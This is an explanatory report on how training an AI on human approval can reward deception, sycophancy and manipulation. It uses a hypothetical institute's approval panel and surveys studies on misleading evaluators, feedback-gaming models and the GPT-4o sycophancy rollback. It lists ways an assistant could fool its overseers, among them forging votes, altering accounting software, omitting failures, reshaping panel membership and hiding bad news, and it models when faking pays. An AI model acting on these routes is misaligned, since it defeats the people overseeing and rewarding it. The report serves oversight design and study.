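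### When the people who approve see only part of the work

When human raters see only part of an assistant's work, training on their ratings can favour misleading work, even if the assistant has no intent to cheat. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that people now judge AI agents mainly on final results, without checking the reasoning and actions behind them.

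Their paper restates some arithmetic from earlier work. A way of working has a true value, J, and a value as it appears to the evaluators, J_obs. The evaluation error is J_obs − J. If the best way of working is worth 10 but looks like 8 to evaluators who see only part of it, its error is −2. If training instead settles on another way that is worth 7, that way must look like at least 8, so its error is at least +1. The error has to rise by at least 3 to offset the 3 points of true value lost.

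The error can improve because people overestimate the work more, or because they underestimate it less. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, define a failure of each kind. Both definitions compare the trained system with the best possible one:

- Deceptive inflation occurs when people overestimate the system's work by more, on average, and the work looks better to them.
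- Overjustification occurs when people underestimate the system's work by less, on average, and the work is actually worse.

Lang and colleagues proved that if RLHF produces a system that looks as good as possible to its evaluators but isn't truly the best, that system must show at least one of these failures compared with any truly best system that looks worse. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the evaluators and that training has unlimited comparisons to learn from. It also assumes that evaluators choose between two pieces of work according to the usual RLHF formula, applied to what they believe happened rather than what did. Real evaluators are less consistent, and Lang and colleagues expect results in practice to be at least as bad.

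Their two examples concern an agent that installs software while the user sees only a log. In the first, an installation can fail, and the agent can add a command that keeps error messages out of the log. When nothing appears, the user can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried. If the user thinks hiding is unlikely, the agent learns to hide its errors, which is called deceptive inflation. In the second, a successful installation normally leaves no message, and a user who is too suspicious assumes that the agent skipped it. The agent then learns to print a long, detailed log that the user would rather not read, which is called overjustification. The institute therefore can't solve the problem just by telling its panel to be more suspicious, because members who suspect everything will teach the assistant to add excessive appendices to its work.

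When Lang and colleagues trained small agents on a simulated user's choices, the agents switched from hiding errors to installing normally where the theory predicted. In the logging example, the predictions failed in only four of the settings tested. Collecting more ratings would not fix the first failure, because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent used the command that hides errors. No one can therefore infer from the ratings how much the user minds the command.

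In *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Scott Emmons, who worked on the paper, illustrated the two failures to Filan with memories of being told to clean the house as a child. Sweeping dirt under the couch was deceptive inflation. Carrying the broom past his parents while they were trying to watch television in the living room, so that they would see him working, was overjustification. Emmons stressed that neither definition requires the AI to have any idea of what people believe, because it can learn both behaviors by trial and error.

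Filan questioned whether overjustification is always bad, because designers who worry about an AI's behaviour may be glad to give something up for extra information about it. That seems right for a research assistant that nobody has much reason to trust yet. A list of every failed experiment takes time to read, but the institute has decided it is worth reading. Under the definition, the extra information is a failure only when the work is worse overall, which depends on how much the institute values being able to check it.

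The institute may be more exposed than the theorem suggests, because the research assistant writes the report on which the panel votes. Lang and colleagues assume that what people see depends on the state of the world and not directly on the agent's actions. They therefore exclude agents that report on their own work, such as an AI that manages your savings and assures you that they are growing.

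### The approval panel's diagram

In the institute's own diagram, the assistant's work is the decision node, the credits are the utility node, and everything in between is a chance node.

```
assistant's work → experiments → laboratory records → members' beliefs → votes → vote count → credits
assistant's work → report → members' beliefs
assistant's work → members' feelings and loyalties → votes
assistant's work → who sits on the panel → votes
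assistant's work → accounts software → credits
```

The first line is the path the institute wants the assistant to use. Even on this path, good research earns credits only after the panel learns about it, so a treatment that helps patients earns the assistant nothing if nobody on the panel ever hears that it helped.

The utility node is at the credits rather than the votes because the institute doesn't know which the assistant wants. If the node were at the votes, the diagram would leave out the vote count and the accounts software.

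There is no arrow straight from the assistant's work to the laboratory records, because the specification says that the assistant cannot edit them. A technician should test this claim before anybody relies on it. Working along the arrows, and adding what the specification says about second votes, the institute finds these exposed points:

- The assistant chooses the experiments, so it can avoid any that might produce an embarrassing result. The records will be complete and still give a flattering picture.
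- The laboratory records are only as good as what goes into them. If a technician types in results that the assistant has read out, or if some tests run on a computer outside the system, the assistant can mislead the panel without editing anything.
- The assistant writes the report, so it can leave out a failure, describe a weak result as promising, or make the document so long that members stop checking it against the records.
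- Members may come to like, fear or depend on the assistant, especially if they also use it for other things. A patient who relies on it for medical advice may find it hard to vote against its work.
- Somebody draws the panel by lot each year and replaces members who resign. An assistant that maintains the list of eligible patients, or makes meetings unpleasant for its critics, can change who votes.
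- Signed votes pass through a count before they become credits. The assistant could forge a signature or alter the total.
- The assistant could alter the accounts software, or the training figures if they are in a separate database.
- A credit lapses if the panel learns something important and votes again with a different result. The assistant therefore gains by keeping later bad news from the members, just as the agent in the gridworld gained by walking around the user.

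## Comparing the cost of earning the good with the cost of faking it

The institute now has a list of eight places where the assistant could cheat, but the list doesn't show whether cheating would be worth the effort. Breaking into the accounts might take the assistant months or a few seconds, and a trick that is too much trouble for this year's model may be easy for next year's. The institute therefore has to ask whether the assistant would do better by honest research than by cheating today, and whether that will still be true when the assistant is more capable.

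### A simple model

The model below is an illustration made for this report, with invented numbers. It treats credits as a wage, so the assistant does whatever leaves it best off. Of the model's five quantities, p is a probability and the other four share a unit, which stands for whatever the assistant cares about.

- V is the value of one credit to the assistant.
- e is the cost of earning a credit, including computing, waiting and failed attempts.
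- f is the cost of faking one, either by forging the credit or by misleading the panel.
- p is the chance that somebody catches the fake and cancels the credit.
- L is any further loss when that happens, such as a suspension.

An honest credit leaves the assistant with V − e. A fake always costs f, and with probability p it also costs the credit and the penalty, so on average it leaves V − f − p(V + L). If a fake credit is worth as much to the assistant as a real one, earning is at least as good when

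e − f ≤ p(V + L).

The left side is what the assistant saves by faking, and the right side is what it can expect to lose through getting caught.

| | Faking is hard | Faking is easy |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a credit, V | 10 | 10 |
| Further loss, L | 5 | 5 |
| Cost of earning, e | 4 | 2 |
| Cost of faking, f | 3 | 0.1 |
| Chance of getting caught, p | 30% | 5% |
| Result of earning | 10 − 4 = 6 | 10 − 2 = 8 |
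| Result of faking | 10 − 3 − 4.5 = 2.5 | 10 − 0.1 − 0.75 = 9.15 |
| Result of faking if only genuine credits have value | −3 − 1.5 = −4.5 | −0.1 − 0.25 = −0.35 |

Honest work yields more in the right-hand column than in the left, but the assistant switches to faking because the return from faking has risen by more. An institute that tracked only the cost of honest research would see an improvement and miss the switch. To make honesty the better choice again, the institute would have to raise the chance of catching a fake from 5% to about 13%, or raise L from 5 to 28.

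An assistant that values only genuine credits loses by faking in both columns, because it gets nothing it wants in return. If it also puts some value on fakes, earning still comes out ahead in the right-hand column as long as a fake is worth less to it than about 88% of a genuine credit. When honest work is this easy, a fairly mild preference for genuine credits would be enough to make earning the better choice.

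The inequality assumes that the assistant has to choose between earning a credit and faking the same one. If it can do both, it will compare an extra forged credit with no credit. Even when faking is hard, a forgery is worth 2.5, so the assistant would write honest reports and also forge extra credits. To make those extra forgeries worthless, the institute would have to catch 47% of them in the left-hand column and 66% in the right. The institute could avoid this stricter test by allowing at most one credit per panel meeting, so that a forged credit replaces an honest one.

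False alarms matter too. If the institute wrongly cancels a share m of honest credits, with the same penalty, the condition becomes

e − f ≤ (p − m)(V + L).

A panel that catches 30% of fakes deters the assistant in the left-hand column. If the panel also mistakes 25% of honest reports for fakes, the right side shrinks from 4.5 to 0.75, and faking becomes the assistant's better option. A suspicious panel helps the institute only if it can tell fake reports from honest ones.

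If the credits are a training signal, the assistant can learn to fake without ever comparing the two options. When 95% of fakes succeed and the panel approves only 60% of honest reports, training reinforces attempts at faking more often than attempts at research. The resources the research takes make little difference unless the training procedure penalizes using them.

### What greater capability does to the costs

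Greater capability lowers the cost of both earning and faking, which would be harmless if the two costs fell by the same proportion. If both costs in the left-hand column fell by 90%, the assistant would save only 0.1 by faking, so a 1% chance of getting caught would be enough to deter it.

But some of the cost of honest work may not fall. Nine people still have to read the report, and a year-long trial still takes a year, however quickly the assistant thinks. Suppose these delays make up 2 of the 4 units that honest work costs in the left-hand column. As computing becomes nearly free, e approaches 2 and f approaches 0. Earning is then the better choice only if the delays cost the assistant no more than p(V + L), which here requires catching at least 13% of fakes.

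Misleading people can also become easier. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, point out that a system has little reason to try to change people if it has little power over them, but often has a reason if it can influence them easily. They add that planning over a long period gives a system more opportunities. An assistant that couldn't win over a sceptical patient with one report might do so over a year of friendly conversations.

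The chance of detection could rise or fall as models improve, because better models can write more convincing fakes and also find more flaws in them. People without help seem to be getting worse at spotting fakes, at least with pictures. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, American adults recognised images from early versions of the image generator Midjourney about 71% of the time, but images from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time. A detection rate that looks respectable can be nearly worthless, since a person tossing a coin would catch half the fakes but also wrongly flag half the genuine pictures, which makes p − m zero. The institute can't apply the 54% figure to its own panel, because reading a medical report is a different task and the panel has laboratory records to compare the report with.

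The further loss L may rise if a more capable assistant has a better job to lose, but may fall if the assistant can find what it wants elsewhere or copy itself beyond the institute's reach.

### How fast AI work is getting cheaper

Published estimates of how fast AI prices are falling vary widely. In September 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimated that they were falling 13-fold a year. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found rates from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the standard a model had to reach. For instance, the price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year.

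*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) calculated the cost of running whole benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, and found that the price of a given score fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found that the price of a given amount of text at constant quality fell much more slowly, by about 40% a year, from January 2025 to July 2026.

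| Estimate | What it follows | Price after a year of something that costs $100 now |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Completing tasks to a given standard | About $8 |
| Epoch AI, earlier | Text from models that reach a given score | 11 cents to $11 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Running a benchmark at a given score, on the best-value models | $10 to $20 |
| Zhu | Text of a given quality, across the models on sale | About $60 |

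The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Gundlach and colleagues focus on models that no earlier model beat on both price and score, while Zhu's index covers the whole market. Newer models also tend to write more text for each task, so an answer can be expensive even when the price per page is low. Zhu's estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. It shows no fall between January and July 2026, and Zhu could not establish that the quality-adjusted price of a completed task had fallen.

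The best-value models probably matter most for faking, because a forger can use the cheapest model whose output will pass. Honest research on a hard problem may need the best model available, and Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running frontier models rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. If the panel doesn't raise its standards, faking could become much cheaper while honest work at the frontier becomes more expensive.

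Epoch AI, replying to the writer Toby Ord, argued that such expense may not last, because the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly. That helps the institute if it keeps setting problems of the same difficulty, but helps less if the director sets a harder problem each time the assistant improves.

The price of human time doesn't fall along with the price of AI. Suppose a report uses $90 of computing, and nine members each spend two hours reading it at $50 an hour, for a total of $900. After two years, the computing would cost about $32 at Zhu's rate, or 90 cents if prices fell 10-fold a year, so the whole report would cost about $932 or $901. When honest work depends on people, how fast AI prices fall soon makes little difference to the total cost.

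The institute pays the panel, so the burden on the assistant is mainly the wait while the panel reads. The director has to cover the bill, almost all of which is for people. A Redwood Research analysis found that AI progress is just as fast when spending on AI is capped at a fixed fraction of what a person would cost for the same task. If that continues, the panel will look more extravagant every year, and the director may cut its reading time, which would make faking easier.

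### How forgers and checkers respond to each other

*Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974) applies a similar comparison to people, assuming that they commit an offence if they expect it to benefit them more than other uses of the same time and resources. On this account, criminals differ from other people in their costs and benefits rather than in their basic motives. Higher legal earnings therefore reduce crime, much as a lower e reduces faking.

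Becker also compares the chance of conviction with the severity of punishment. Halving the chance and doubling the severity leaves the expected punishment unchanged, so it deters someone indifferent to risk equally well. Since police and courts cost money, the cheapest way to deter such people would be to convict very few offenders and punish them severely. But Becker cites studies of seven American felonies in which offenders generally responded more to the chance of conviction than to the severity of punishment. In his theory, this means that they liked risk, so the cheapest policy would deter them less.

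The institute has another reason to prioritize detection. In Becker's model the offender pays a penalty but keeps the proceeds, whereas the institute cancels the fake credit. When faking is easy, doubling p adds 0.75 to the expected cost of a fake, while doubling L adds only 0.25. This holds even for an assistant that is indifferent to risk.

Because catching offenders is expensive, Becker also asks how many offences society should tolerate. The institute can sensibly tolerate a few flattering summaries, but not an attempt to take over the accounts, because an assistant that succeeds can set p to zero for every later credit.

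So far f and p have been fixed numbers, but a forger can spend more to make a better fake, and a checker can look harder. *The Economics of Counterfeiting* (Quercioli and Smith, 2015) models both choices for banknotes. Forgers choose the quality of their notes, and better notes cost more to make. Everyone else chooses how carefully to inspect a note before accepting it. New forgers enter the business until it stops being profitable. A person who accepts a fake loses money only if the next person notices it, so people have more reason to inspect carefully when others do.

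| Change | Share of notes that are fake | Quality of fakes | Effort spent checking | Chance of spotting a fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faking gets cheaper | Rises | Rises | Rises | Falls if the cost of extra quality falls fast enough |
| Checking gets cheaper | Falls | Falls | Falls | Rises |
| Penalties rise | Falls | Usually falls | Falls | Falls |

The last row covers severe penalties, which reduce forgery in the model but also lead people to check less. If an institute announced a severe punishment for faking, its panel might only skim the records.

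With p fixed, the inequality implies that a higher V favours honesty, because the assistant loses more if somebody cancels a fake credit. In Quercioli and Smith's model, more valuable notes also attract better forgeries, but people inspect them so much more carefully that they still catch a larger share of the fakes. Those people are protecting their own money, whereas a panel member loses nothing by approving a bad report. The institute therefore can't assume that members will read more carefully when credits are worth more.

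Quercioli and Smith tested their predictions on data, mostly from the US Secret Service, covering millions of fake notes. In the 1990s, scanners and colour printers made forgery cheap. Among the fake $20 notes that reached the public, excluding those from Colombia, the share made digitally rose from 14% in 1995 to 88% in 1998. The share of counterfeit money that the authorities seized before it entered circulation fell from about 90% in 1970–1985 to about 20% in 2000–2007.

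The dollar survived cheap forgery, though. Only about one note in 10,000 was fake, partly because the government redesigned the currency every seven to ten years. In the 1970s, Canada introduced multicoloured notes, which were easy to recognise and hard to print. The rate at which fakes turned up fell by 93% to 99% from its peak, depending on the denomination, but the drop was temporary.

This history gives some reassurance that easily made fakes won't overwhelm every check. But people who use dollar bills inspect them in their own interest, and the police can arrest forgers. In the model, checking also declines as fakes become rare, so it never eliminates them. The institute can do better by committing to a fixed number of audits, whether or not it has found fakes recently.

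### Whether faking wins in the end

The pessimistic argument is that a sufficiently capable assistant could skip the research and still produce everything an honest one would show the panel, because the panel sees reports and records rather than the research itself. The faking assistant would always do less work than the honest one. As its fakes improved, p would approach zero, and so would the right side of the inequality. The left side would stay positive because honest work would still have to wait for people.

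This argument is strong when everything the checkers see passes through the assistant, but weaker when they have evidence from elsewhere. To fake a drug trial thoroughly, the assistant would need matching records at the hospital, the pharmacy and the laboratory, as well as patients who remembered taking the pills. Forging all that might take more work than running the trial, and forging only part of it would leave a mismatch that somebody could find. Other work is hard to fake because checkers can test the product directly. If a reliable program checks a mathematical proof line by line, the assistant gains little from a proof that merely looks right.

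Checkers can use AI too, but this lowers the share of fakes only if it improves checking by more than AI improves faking. In Quercioli and Smith's model, the share of fakes stays the same if new technology lets forgers make a note twice as good at the same cost and also lets people check a note of any given quality with half the effort. The panel's software has an advantage if it can read records that the assistant can't alter, while the assistant has an advantage if it can test its fakes on a copy of that software until one gets through.

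The institute could also make honest work less burdensome. The assistant can never save more than e by faking, so once e is below p(V + L), even an effortless fake isn't worth the risk. When faking is easy in the model, p(V + L) is 0.75, and delays that add 2 to e are enough to keep honesty from being the assistant's better option. The institute could shorten some of these delays by holding panel meetings more often. But if it saves time by giving members less to read, p may fall too, and the institute may be no better off.

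Repeated dealings can raise L. When faking is easy, each honest report brings the assistant 8, so it would lose 32 if suspended for the next four reports, more than the 28 needed to make honesty the better choice. Even if the assistant discounts future reports, the threat of permanent dismissal is enough as long as each report is worth at least 78% of the one before, which doesn't require an especially patient assistant.

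The threat has limits. If p falls to 0.1%, L has to be 1,890, or about 236 reports' worth of honest gains. An assistant may have almost nothing to lose if it expects the institute to replace it next month or doesn't care what happens to its other copies. One that expects to control the accounts soon may regard dismissal as a temporary inconvenience. The institute also has to be willing to suspend an assistant its research depends on, and the assistant may doubt that the institute would do so.

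All of these replies get weaker as p, the chance of detection, approaches zero. At zero, larger penalties have no effect, and honest work can compete with faking only if it takes no more effort. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether checkers can keep a source of evidence that the assistant doesn't control. If they can, cheap AI need not favour cheating, but if they can't, the pessimists are probably right about any assistant that is content with a fake.

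### The numbers nobody has

Nobody appears to have measured all the quantities in the inequality for any real AI. Developers can record how much computing an honest report uses and how long the report waits for the panel. They don't know how much a model values a credit, how much less it values a fake one, or how much it minds a suspension. If the model wants only a limited number of credits, V may drop sharply once it has enough.

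The cost of the best available fake is also unknown, because developers learn only about the fakes that someone can find. Banknotes present the same difficulty. The Secret Service can count the fakes people hand in, but Quercioli and Smith have to infer how many still circulate.

The institute can at least test its panel by slipping known fakes among the genuine reports, then counting how many fakes the members catch and how many genuine reports they reject. Suppose they catch 10 fakes out of 50 and reject no genuine reports. Their catch rate is 20%, above the 13% that the institute needs when faking is easy. But with only 50 fakes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 33%. The result also applies only to fakes as good as the ones the institute knew how to make.

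## Checking whether the people who give approval are being manipulated

Suppose every credit in the assistant's account matches a signed majority vote, so nobody has forged anything. The panel approved 60 of the assistant's 100 reports last year and 75 of 100 this year. We can't tell from the account whether the assistant has become better at research or better at winning over the nine panel members.

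### The four elements of manipulation

An assistant manipulates the panel when it gets real votes by deceiving, pressuring or changing the members. This definition doesn't specify what to measure, but *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, by Carroll and colleagues, breaks manipulation into four elements, and the institute could look for each one.

| Element | Meaning | A test at the institute | Weakness of the test |
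|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Influencing people would raise the system's reward | Look for paths on the diagram that run through members' beliefs or feelings to the credits | A path shows that influence could pay, not that the assistant uses it |
| Intent | The influence is part of a plan, not an accident | Change what wins votes and see whether the assistant adapts | Researchers don't agree on what counts as planning |
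| Covertness | People don't know how the system is trying to change them | Ask members how the assistant tried to persuade them | Members may not know, and the question may suggest an answer |
| Harm | People end up worse off than they would have been | Show members everything and let them vote again | Somebody has to decide which changes are for the worse |

Carroll and colleagues don't settle on one definition of manipulation, because each element causes problems. A definition that requires intent depends on something nobody can yet measure reliably, but without that requirement, a system that misled somebody once by chance would count as a manipulator. Influence alone isn't manipulation either, since a program that chooses maths exercises is supposed to change what students believe.

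They also treat open pressure as coercion rather than manipulation, because the victim knows about it. The institute should look for both, since a frightened member's vote is no better evidence about the report than a deceived member's vote.

The second vote is the most useful test for a payment scheme because it needs no theory of what goes on inside the assistant. If members withdraw their approval once they have seen everything, the assistant didn't earn it, even if it didn't mean to mislead them. The test fails if the assistant has changed how the members think, because they will vote the same way again. People also change their minds for good reasons, and distinguishing those changes from manipulation is a separate problem.

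### Training models on approval

In 2024, two groups of researchers tested whether training on approval would produce manipulation nobody had asked for. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, used human evaluators and two tasks with known right answers. In one task, a small language model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, a similar model wrote short programs.

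The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, using either a reward model that had learned from people's verdicts on similar arguments or one that had learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots' answers. For programs, they based the reward on passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests of their own.

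Then 35 experienced readers and 10 engineering and computer science students judged work the models had produced before and after training, without knowing which was which. They earned more for correct judgments. Readers had three minutes for each answer, and students had ten minutes for each program.

| | Questions, reward from similar verdicts | Questions, reward from Chatbot Arena | Programming |
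|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong work that evaluators approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. With the first reward, readers choosing between two answers ended up doing worse than chance. The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the rise.

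Before training, the question-answering model often contradicted itself or invented irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, it argued consistently for wrong answers and invented more plausible evidence, including statistics. The programming model wrote hard-to-read code that passed the evaluators' own tests. In one example, its program passed 27% of the full set of tests and the earlier model's program passed 58%, but the evaluators noticed only that the earlier model's program was wrong.

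The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they weren't getting lazy. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct work instead, the models improved, and their remaining errors fooled people far less often. This is good evidence that the flawed reward caused the problem. But the evaluators were short of time and gave only yes-or-no verdicts. Patients with two hours and a complete list of experiments might do better.

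*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studies rewards from users rather than paid evaluators. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave a thumbs up or down. The researchers trained Llama on this feedback, collected new conversations and repeated the process.

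They chose four settings in which users might reward bad behaviour, and the model learned a different form of it in each:

- When a user wanted to take drugs or commit violence, it encouraged them.
- When a booking failed, it said that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk the user out of the trip.
- When a user was unsure about a harmful step, such as starting to smoke, it left out the risks.
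- When a user held extreme political views, it agreed strongly.

In the first setting, which resembled therapy, it seemed unrealistic that every user would reward such encouragement, so the researchers made only some users "gameable", meaning that harmful behaviour could win their approval. Each conversation came with a description of the user, which presented gameable users as gullible or dependent and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and give everyone else appropriate advice. The descriptions didn't have to call anyone gullible, because the model could learn to use other differences between the groups.

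This model scored no differently from the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. Adding safety examples to the training data made models score better on such tests but hardly reduced the harmful behaviour, even when those examples made up 75% of the data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. But in the booking setting, the filtering led the model to stop claiming success and instead steer users away from booking, which is harder to catch.

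Williams and colleagues also let a trained model reason privately before it replied. In that reasoning, the model almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, so an overseer checking it for harmful intent would usually have found an apparent wish to help.

The experiment had no real users, so it doesn't show how often real feedback would have these effects. Williams and colleagues argue that such feedback from a small minority of users would be enough. They also note that a model usually knows nothing about the paid evaluator who will judge its work, so it can learn only tricks that work on evaluators in general. The institute loses that protection if its assistant knows the nine patients and remembers how they voted.

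### The GPT-4o rollback

A related problem appeared in a widely used product the following year. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and the new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it was more likely to tell people what they wanted to hear, including by agreeing with their mistakes. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

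OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, so it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version.

The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that together these changes had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It thought user feedback had probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither explanation rests on a published experiment that separates the effect of the thumbs ratings from that of the other changes, so the cause is plausible but unproven.

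The model had done well in OpenAI's automated tests before release, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the users' response, a decision it later called wrong. It has since said it will hold back a release over such concerns even when the metrics are good.

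Users' approval was therefore part of both the reward and the evidence that the training had worked. If users like being agreed with, more agreement will raise both. The institute would make the same mistake if it judged its assistant by the panel's approval rate.

OpenAI raised concerns about mental health and emotional dependence but did not say how many users the update had harmed. The harm from agreeing with users depends heavily on the subject. In medicine or law, agreeing with a mistaken user can confirm an unsafe belief or make them more committed to a decision that goes against expert advice.

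### How a slight preference for agreement grows

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how a small bias in people's ratings can produce a large change in a model. Suppose a user states a false belief, and raters compare an answer that agrees with an answer that corrects it. They may prefer agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the mistake. The reward model learns that preference, and training then amplifies it.

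In the idealised version of RLHF that the paper analyses, training multiplies the original chance of each answer by e^(βr), then rescales the results to add up to 100%. Here r is the answer's score and β measures how hard training pushes for reward.

To take invented numbers, suppose raters prefer agreement 55% of the time. The usual formula turns this into a score gap of about 0.2. If the model originally agreed with mistaken users 20% of the time, and all answers of each kind have the same score, training changes that rate as follows:

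| Strength of training, β | How often the model agrees with a mistaken user |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 93% |

The raters' preference stays at 55% throughout. What changes is how hard training exploits it.

A majority preference for agreement doesn't always make a model more sycophantic, because the reward model's scores reflect how strong preferences are as well as their direction. Suppose raters prefer agreement 60% of the time in nine-tenths of comparisons, but only 1% of the time in the remaining tenth, where the mistake is dangerous. Agreement still wins about 54% of the time overall, but it scores slightly lower on average than correction, so light training would make the model less sycophantic. Under heavier training, a few agreeing answers with very high scores can reverse this. If the original model almost never agrees with a false belief, training has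 little to amplify.

Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on questions in which a user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a reply. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on the questions where agreeing responses had scored higher and reduced it on the rest.

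They propose subtracting a penalty whenever the model agrees with a false belief, and prove that a penalty of the right size is the smallest correction that stops training from making sycophancy worse. However, the penalty needs a reliable detector of agreement, which a model might learn to fool, and they haven't yet tested whether such a small correction works better than cruder ones.

They also suspect that the bias is strongest when the person who asked the question rates the answer. If so, the institute should be careful about letting a patient who proposed a line of research vote on whether it is working.

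### Whether people notice a changed verdict

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that the institute could catch problems by asking members to confirm their votes. In the study, 50 people compared pairs of chatbot answers, as raters do for RLHF, and sometimes had to explain their choice on the next page. On four of each person's 20 comparisons, that page showed the answer they had rejected and said they had chosen it.

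Participants failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 reported none. Psychologists call this choice blindness. In 21% of the swaps, people's explanations drew on the answer they had rejected. In about a third, the explanation still fitted their real choice, so some memory of it had survived even though they raised no objection.

In a separate experiment, Wu used software to reverse some of the preferences in a large training set and measured the damage to reward models. Reversing about 16% of the preferences halved the average gap between a smaller model's scores for preferred and rejected answers, while a larger model's gap halved at about 33%. Accuracy, the usual check, hardly showed the damage. It fell by only 2.5 percentage points in the smaller model when 20% of the preferences were reversed. Reversing the closest calls did far more harm than reversing the clearest ones,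 and people have the weakest preferences to remember in close calls.

The swaps came after people had chosen and did not alter the recorded choices, so the 91% does not estimate how many preferences in real training data are wrong. Panel members who have spent two hours on one report may also remember their vote better than people comparing short, unfamiliar texts. But a member who is wrongly told "you approved this report" may still agree and give reasons, so the institute should compare its records with the signed ballots instead of relying on members' memories.

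### How persuasive AI is when someone asks it to persuade

The more persuasive an assistant is, the more easily it can win votes for bad work. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared recent AI models with skilled human persuaders in four experiments involving 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed the policy by text for about 14 minutes, then rated their agreement again.

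The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had paid time to research them and could win bonuses. They moved opinions 8.3 points further than a non-political chat did, and the AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters. Then 43 of the debaters had about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. After the coaching, the AI still moved opinions 4.1 points further than they did.

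The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit also cut its checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12.

The total number of claims a persuader made predicted how persuasive it was better than the number of accurate claims did. When more of its claims were false, people were barely more likely to feel that it had made things up. A panel could therefore find a report informative partly because of its false claims.

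In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a real £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, professional canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This is somewhat reassuring about lasting changes in public opinion, but less so for an institute whose members vote soon after they finish reading.

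These experiments measured how well an AI can persuade when told to, so they can't show whether it would try to without being asked, or whether it would do so to get approval. A very persuasive assistant might never manipulate its panel, while a much weaker one might mislead the panel without any instruction, as the models trained by Wen and colleagues did. The evidence that approval training produces manipulation comes mostly from small models and simulated users, while the evidence of great persuasive skill comes from frontier models told to persuade. None of these experiments trained a frontier model on real people's approval and then checked whether it manipulated them.

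The speed result suggests that limiting how much the assistant can write to members would be an easy precaution. The limit should not apply to the list of experiments, because the list comes from the laboratory records and members need all of it.

### Making people who approve of anything

An assistant could also change the panel members' standards instead of their opinion of a particular report, which would inflate its payment by making each vote easier to get. Armstrong's *Optimisation in manipulating humans* considers an AI that is instructed to satisfy human preferences and can also change those preferences. It might turn people into "engineered fanatics", who want whatever the AI can most easily provide, or into "yes-men", who agree to anything it suggests. A fanatic on the panel might approve only quick analyses of old data, while a yes-man would approve any work the assistant submitted,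 including a drug trial or an empty report.

The post suggests a way to catch an AI that makes fanatics. Suppose the AI gets 10 points for doing cancer research well if that's what people want, and 1 point for doing malaria research well if they want that instead. If it can't influence what they want, swapping the 10 and the 1 should make no difference, because its best plan is still to do whatever they ask. If it can influence them, it will push them towards cancer research before the swap and malaria research after it. Designers could therefore change the scoring and see whether people's wishes change too.

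This test fails if the AI can turn people into yes-men who agree to anything. The AI will do so under either scoring, and those people will then accept whichever project brings 10 points. The post does not include a replacement for the test.

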